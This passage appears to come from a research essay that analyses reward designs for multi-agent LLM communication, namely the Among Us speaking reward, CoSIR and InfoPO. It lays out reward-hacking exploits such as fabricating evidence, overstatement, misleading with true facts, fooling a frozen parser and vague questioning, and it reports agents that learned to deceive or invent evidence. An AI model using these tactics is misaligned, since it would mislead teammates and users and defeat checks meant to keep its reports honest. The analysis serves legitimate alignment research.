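The formula rewards this behaviour because the reward depends on whether listeners end up with the right belief, not on whether the message is true. It also rewards overstatement. Suppose a speaker is 60% sure that Green is the imposter and 40% sure that it is Pink. If the speaker passes on those odds, a listener that adopts them gives the true imposter an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the speaker makes the listener certain of Green, the average is 0.6.

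A logarithmic score reverses this preference. Passing on the true odds scores −0.97 bits on average, while creating false certainty scores about −5.3 with the limit of 1 in 10,000. It would discourage exaggeration but wouldn't penalise a false story that supports the right belief. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this change. They suggest that small models may also invent things because they recall events imprecisely.

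### Team surprisal

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* uses a logarithmic score and adds checks on what the speaker says. Its method, CoSIR, trains language models on a game with a table that rates four options on five attributes. Each rating is −1, 0 or +1, and the option with the highest total is best. Two to four agents each see part of the table, discuss it in ordinary language and choose an option.

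A program calculates the value of a message as follows:

1. For each agent, consider every complete table that has a single best option and fits the ratings the agent has seen or heard.
2. Take the share of those tables in which each option wins as the probability that it is best.
3. Find the agent's surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability of the truly best option.
4. Add up the surprisals of all agents to get the team surprisal.
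5. Subtract the team surprisal after the other agents receive the message from the team surprisal before it.

Suppose only one agent knows that option A has a safety rating of +1, and sharing this with two listeners raises the probability each assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each listener's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits in total.

The paper's appendix shows that the speaker receives somewhat less than this. In the training games, listeners miss ordinary messages 30% of the time, so the program multiplies the value by 0.7. It then subtracts 0.01 for each rating stated, which leaves 1.39. A speaker who repeats a rating that both listeners already have loses 0.01, but repetition can still earn something if a listener missed the first message.

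### Checks on evidence and the cost of a message

A speaker could invent a rating that happens to favour the right option. CoSIR therefore rewards only correct ratings that the speaker has seen in its own briefing or received from a teammate. A lucky guess loses 0.05, of which 0.01 is for sending the message and 0.04 is for fabrication. An invented rating that lowers two listeners' probability of the right option from 1/2 to 1/4 loses 1.45, because the speaker is also penalised for that drop. An agent that accurately repeats a teammate's false rating loses only the 0.01 for sending the message.

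True ratings can also mislead temporarily. If the best option has one poor rating, sharing that rating early may lower everyone's confidence in the option. CoSIR sets the information value of a supported statement to at least zero, so the speaker loses only 0.01 for sharing the poor rating.

The table shows the exploits that each rule should prevent and what it leaves open, worked out from the formulas.

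| Rule | Exploit it blocks | Remaining opening |
|---|---|---|
| Value depends on each listener's record | Repeating known ratings | Persuasion that states no ratings |
| Speaker needs evidence | Lucky guesses | Arguments the program doesn't recognise as claims |
| Fabrication penalty | Harmless invention at the price of a true statement | Lies that bring a large gain elsewhere |
| Cost of 0.01 per rating | Padding messages with old ratings | Padding with other text |
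| Floor at zero for supported statements | Hiding unfavourable facts | Choosing true facts in order to mislead |
| Corrections ignore the speaker's own earlier error | Creating an error to earn a reward for fixing it | None through the speaker's own error |
| Limits on rewards for questions | Asking the same question repeatedly | Questions that nobody answers |

The correction rule matters because CoSIR limits the total loss for statements in one message to 2. Suppose an invented rating lowers the probability that three listeners give the truth from 1/2 to 1/8. The weighted damage is 4.2, but the speaker loses only 2. If correcting the rating restored the probability to 1/2 and earned the full 4.2, the speaker would gain 2.2 from the two messages together. CoSIR prevents this by valuing the correction as if the speaker had never made the false statement. It also credits each statement only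 with its own reward, so training would not reinforce a lie for the sake of a later correction.

With the floor at zero, total reward no longer matches total learning. If one true rating lowers the listener's probability from 1/2 to 1/4 and another returns it to 1/2, the speaker earns 0.68 after costs even though the probability ends where it started. This is probably a minor problem, since both ratings are true and may help once the listener has more of the table.

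Questions are harder to value because they contain no information. CoSIR rewards an agent for the drop in team surprisal that a truthful answer would cause if everyone except the answering agent received it. It limits this value to 2 bits and multiplies it by the chance that the teammate with the answer will speak again. It cuts the value by 70% if the agent has already heard a rating for that entry, and gives no reward for repeating an unanswered question. It subtracts 0.10 if the agent asks for a rating that it already has or that no teammate has.

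An agent can therefore earn a reward for asking a question that is never answered. However, a teammate loses 0.10 for leaving an answerable question open and at most 0.01 for answering it truthfully, so the rules at least favor answering.

### The fixed parser

All these checks depend on a parser, a program that finds the ratings and questions in each message. It combines fixed rules with a frozen copy of the language model Qwen3-8B. A speaker and listener can't earn the reward by inventing a private code, one of the main ways to collude, because the parser wouldn't recognise its symbols as ratings.

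But the speaker can adapt to the parser's mistakes, as it can to those of any frozen listener. It might find wording that the parser counts as a correct rating but teammates misunderstand. The speaker would still earn the full reward, because CoSIR uses the calculated probabilities and not the teammates' actual beliefs. A sentence such as "we all agree on option B" contains no rating for the parser to check, so it can influence teammates without a fabrication penalty.

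*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* reports no exploit of this kind. This is weak evidence that the parser is safe, because each model trained for only three rounds of 60 games, with 16 candidate messages per turn.

A separate reward encourages agents to use what they hear. Each agent privately chooses an option and states the total rating of every option. Its reward is the calculated probability that its choice is best, given the ratings available to it, plus the share of totals it stated correctly. The calculation treats received ratings as true, but agents aren't rewarded for obeying messages as such.

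### Results on unfamiliar tasks

After training on the rating tables, the models attempted seven other tasks, including mathematics, puzzles and decisions based on scattered facts. They worked in teams or with simulated partners on most of these tasks. CoSIR improved the average score on every task for all three models.

| Model | Sum of seven scores before training | Change with a reward for the team's result | Change with CoSIR |
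|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.6 | +11.1 | +31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.2 | +1.7 | +24.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.0 | +3.1 | +27.9 |

(Each task is scored out of 100, so the gains with CoSIR average about 4 points per task. Some of the individual gains are smaller than the variation between runs.)

The comparison with a reward for the team's result supports CoSIR's rewards as a whole. It doesn't show how much each rule contributed, because the paper reports no experiments that remove the evidence check, fabrication penalty, message cost or floor one at a time. CoSIR also gives feedback on individual statements, while the comparison method gives the same feedback to a whole discussion. Part of the gain may come from this finer feedback rather than from the link to the truth.

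The models did share more evidence after training. On the HiddenBench task, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. In one example from another task, four agents had to count how often a word appeared in their combined lists. Before training, they repeated their own counts without showing the lists, and all settled on 18 when the answer was 5. After training, one agent still miscounted, but it wrote out its list, and a teammate corrected the error.

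The message penalty of 0.01 may work in the training game, but it did not make the agents repeat themselves less in general. A language model judge found repeated steps in 85.6% of conversations from three of the tasks after training, compared with 85.1% before. It found withholding of information in 18.7% after training and 18.5% before.

### Information rewards and broad questions

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward with no term for the truth. Its agent asks a simulated user questions and uses the replies to do a task. The reward is higher when the agent's next action is more probable given the user's reply than it would be if the text "No information found." replaced that reply. The paper equates the average reward with the conditional mutual information between the reply and the next action, given the conversation so far.

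Here the agent is the listener, but it chooses the questions. It might learn to ask broad questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", because a long reply could change its next action a lot without giving it the information it needs. Kong and colleagues tested for this by comparing broad questions with questions about specific missing details, such as an order number.

The full method mixes the information reward with the task reward through a gate. The gate gives more weight to the information reward when several attempts at a task have similar results, and less when the task reward can distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

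| Measure | With gate | Without gate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions among the top 10% of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Broad questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward, specific questions | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward, broad questions | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and information reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
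| Specific minus broad, for responses of similar length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, broad questions earned more than specific ones, and conversations became longer. The agent was training on this reward, so this is direct evidence that an information bonus can favour vague communication. With the gate, specific questions earned more even when responses were similar in length. The gate's value never exceeds one half, so removing it may also have made the bonus larger. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adjusting the weight during training is better than using a smaller fixed weight.

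Training on the information reward alone worked badly. The average score across all tests rose from 0.267 to 0.312 for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 0.326 to 0.319 for Qwen3-4B. With the full method, the two models scored 0.455 and 0.481, respectively.

The substitute text creates another possible exploit. Suppose an agent choosing between actions X and Y picks X 90% of the time after any real reply, but 10% of the time after "No information found." The reply's content has no effect on the action, so the mutual information is zero, yet the average reward is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats. The paper's equality between the two holds only if the agent's behaviour after the substitute text matches its average behaviour over real replies. Kong and colleagues do not report this exploit. They found similar rewards with four different substitutes, but that test doesn't rule it out.

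A truth-based reward would credit a question only if the reply made the correct answer more likely. Kong and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier method, IGPO, which measures information this way.

### What the designer has to know

A truth-based reward requires a known correct answer during training. In Among Us the program has a record of who the imposter is, and in CoSIR it has the complete rating table. For an open question, such as which research plan is best, the designer may have no reliable answer to compare the listener's beliefs with.

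The designer also needs to know what each listener believes. Sarkar and colleagues ask the listeners, which captures what they understood but requires polling every living crewmate between messages. A speaker can also exploit its listeners' weaknesses under this method. CoSIR calculates what an ideal listener would believe, so the speaker can't raise its reward by manipulating a teammate, but a real teammate may draw a different conclusion.

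The calculation is possible because the game is simple. A table with 20 ratings has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions, and CoSIR finds the exact probabilities without listing every version. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) has a similar requirement. It trains a single agent to answer only when the evidence leaves one possibility, and its reward uses a simulator that can verify the exact belief.

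Even an exact calculation can use the wrong assumptions. In 45% of CoSIR's training games, the designers choose tables in which the ratings that everyone sees favour a wrong option, but the program that calculates beliefs does not account for this selection. If an agent learned from this pattern to distrust the option those ratings favour, the reward for private answers could penalise it.

### Honesty when interests conflict

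The imposters in Among Us have a reason to deceive. Sarkar and colleagues reversed their speaking reward, so they earned more when crewmates became less sure who the imposter was. The imposters learned to imitate how the crewmates spoke and to accuse someone else. Crewmates that had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. After several rounds in which each side trained against the other, the crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games.

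This shows that listeners trained on the true answer can partly resist speakers trained to mislead them. But the crewmates invented evidence even though they were rewarded for helping their teammates learn the truth, and the imposters were rewarded for deceiving, so the result doesn't show that a reward for true beliefs makes speakers honest.

CoSIR's evidence checks address honesty more directly, but its agents all have the same goal in training. The penalties would not deter an agent that gained enough from misleading its teammates, because the statements in one message can lose it at most 2. The agent could also reduce the penalty by misleading them with true statements. An invented rating that lowers the probability two listeners assign to the truth from 1/2 to 1/4 carries a penalty of 1.45, while a true rating with the same effect carries a penalty of 0.01.

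The listeners may also become too trusting. CoSIR assigns no probability to a teammate being wrong or dishonest. If a false report contradicts nothing in an agent's own briefing, the agent gets the most reward by believing it, at least until a later report corrects it. On BenchForm, which tests whether models keep to the right answer under pressure from others, the CoSIR models scored 0.6 to 3.3 points higher after training, so they had not become more gullible overall on that test. However, BenchForm does not include a teammate that has learned to deceive them.
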